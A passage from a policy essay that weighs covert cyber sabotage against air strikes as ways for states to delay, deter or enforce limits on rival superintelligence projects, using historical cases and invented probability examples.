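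| How likely is retaliation? | Likely to be mild, judging by past cases, none of which involved a prized AI project | Very likely, and possibly with missiles |
| Does the target learn what the attacker demands? | Only if the attacker claims the operation and states its terms | Only if the attacker states its terms, though the attack itself is obvious |

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a historical case that bears on the first question. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If American leaders would not attack a large rival before it had nuclear weapons, they would presumably be even more reluctant now that China has hundreds. Some might think superintelligence dangerous enough to justify the risk, but a rival could reasonably doubt that the United States would take it.

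Iran's retaliation for attacks on Natanz became more violent as the attacks did. American officials suspected that Iranian hackers who disrupted the websites of American banks from 2011 to 2013 were partly retaliating for Stuxnet. After the 2021 explosion, Iran enriched uranium to a higher level, and after the bombing, it fired missiles. This pattern fits findings from incident datasets and war games, though three attacks on one country are weak evidence.

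To be coercive, even an obvious attack needs a clear demand. Before the 2025 bombing, the United States had been negotiating with Iran and had publicly demanded that it give up enrichment, so Iran knew what Washington wanted and had not agreed. Stuxnet came with no demand. A saboteur who wanted inspections would have to demand them as clearly as a bomber would.

### Which threat a rival would believe

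Hendrycks and colleagues stress that sabotage would be easy to carry out and cause little diplomatic trouble, so a rival has less reason to think an attacker who threatens it is bluffing. It can also be argued that air strikes are the more credible threat, because missiles are visible and a building can't be patched against them as software can. Hendrycks and colleagues say that data centers above ground cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles.

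Both arguments are partly right. The first concerns whether the attacker would act, and the second whether the attack would succeed. A rival has to consider both, so it should multiply the two probabilities.

In the earlier worked example, the rival would stop its project only if it put the chance of successful sabotage above 30 percent. The best sabotage threat had a 36 percent chance of working if the attacker carried it out. If the rival sees an 80 percent chance that the attacker would do so, the overall chance is about 29 percent, just too low to make it stop. Suppose instead that an air strike would work 90 percent of the time, but the rival sees only a 20 percent chance that the attacker would launch one. The overall chance is then 18 percent.

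A weaker rival might put the chance of an air strike at 60 percent. The overall chance would then be 54 percent, well above the threshold. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that air strikes are the more credible threat against a country that can't hit back very hard. Sabotage may be more credible against a nuclear-armed country, though it may still fall below the threshold.

The results of air strikes are also less certain than they may seem. American agencies' estimates of how long the 2025 bombing delayed Iran's nuclear program differed by more than a year. Satellite images can show that a data center has closed, but not the condition of its chips. In the Yandex case, specialists could see that the buildings had burned and were convinced that the supercomputers inside were seriously damaged, but they may have been wrong.

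The better choice depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve:

- **To delay a project quietly**, sabotage is usually better, since the attacker has nobody to convince. Air strikes would make sense only if a delay of weeks were useless and the attacker were prepared for a war.
- **To deter a project**, the answer depends on the rival, as the example suggests. A government that valued superintelligence highly enough might ignore both threats.
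- **To enforce a treaty openly**, secrecy loses most of its value, because MIRI's draft requires the acting state to explain itself. An acknowledged, reversible shutdown of the site's network would be a good first measure. Bombing is plainly force and would need a much stronger justification.

If a government openly uses cyber sabotage to enforce a rule, announces a shutdown, and the site is running again the next morning, everyone will see that it failed. Secret sabotage avoids this problem. Air strikes are less likely to fail so visibly, so a government that has staked its reputation on enforcement may be tempted to use them instead.

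### Bombing if sabotage fails

A government can use more than one method. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage air strikes only if espionage, covert sabotage and open cyberattacks "falter". They also want states to make this sequence clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of something larger.

Combining sabotage with air strikes could make a threat more credible than either alone. Suppose the rival again sees an 80 percent chance of sabotage, and also a 20 percent chance that the attacker would bomb the cluster if the sabotage failed. Sabotage still gives the attacker a 29 percent chance of success. Bombing adds the chance that the attacker is willing to bomb, that the sabotage has failed and that the bombs work, which is 0.2 × 0.64 × 0.9, or about 12 percent. The total chance of success is about 40 percent, enough to make this rival stop. If the failed sabotage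 gave the rival time to protect or move its chips, halving the chance that bombing would work, the total would still be about 35 percent.

The figures don't account for how combining sabotage with air strikes might change the rival's behavior. A rival that believes an intrusion into its cluster may be the first step towards a missile attack has more reason to treat any intrusion as an emergency. It might disperse its chips, hide its next project or strike first. Sabotage is attractive partly because governments have tolerated it, and they may tolerate it less once it comes with a threat of bombing.

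An air strike would also put people nearby in more danger than sabotage would. Many Ukrainian data centers were in ordinary office buildings, and the September 25 Russian strike on Kyiv killed at least three people, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, as governments did with missile silos. This would make an air strike less deadly, but it might make a government more willing to order one.

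The timing of sabotage also affects how long a government has to respond if the developer recovers. Suppose a government discovers a forbidden 90-day run on day 30 and openly shuts down the site's network on day 40. If the developer restores the network on day 50, the government knows at once that it has gained only ten days. It then has 50 days to negotiate, try again or bomb the site before the run ends.

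Quiet corruption gives the attacker much less information. The developer might find the fault and secretly return to a clean checkpoint, and the attacker might not learn that the sabotage had failed until the model was finished. By then the developer could have copied the weights to other sites, so bombing the cluster would no longer get rid of the model. A government that wants to keep air strikes in reserve would therefore do better to begin with a visible cyberattack than with a hidden one modeled on Stuxnet.
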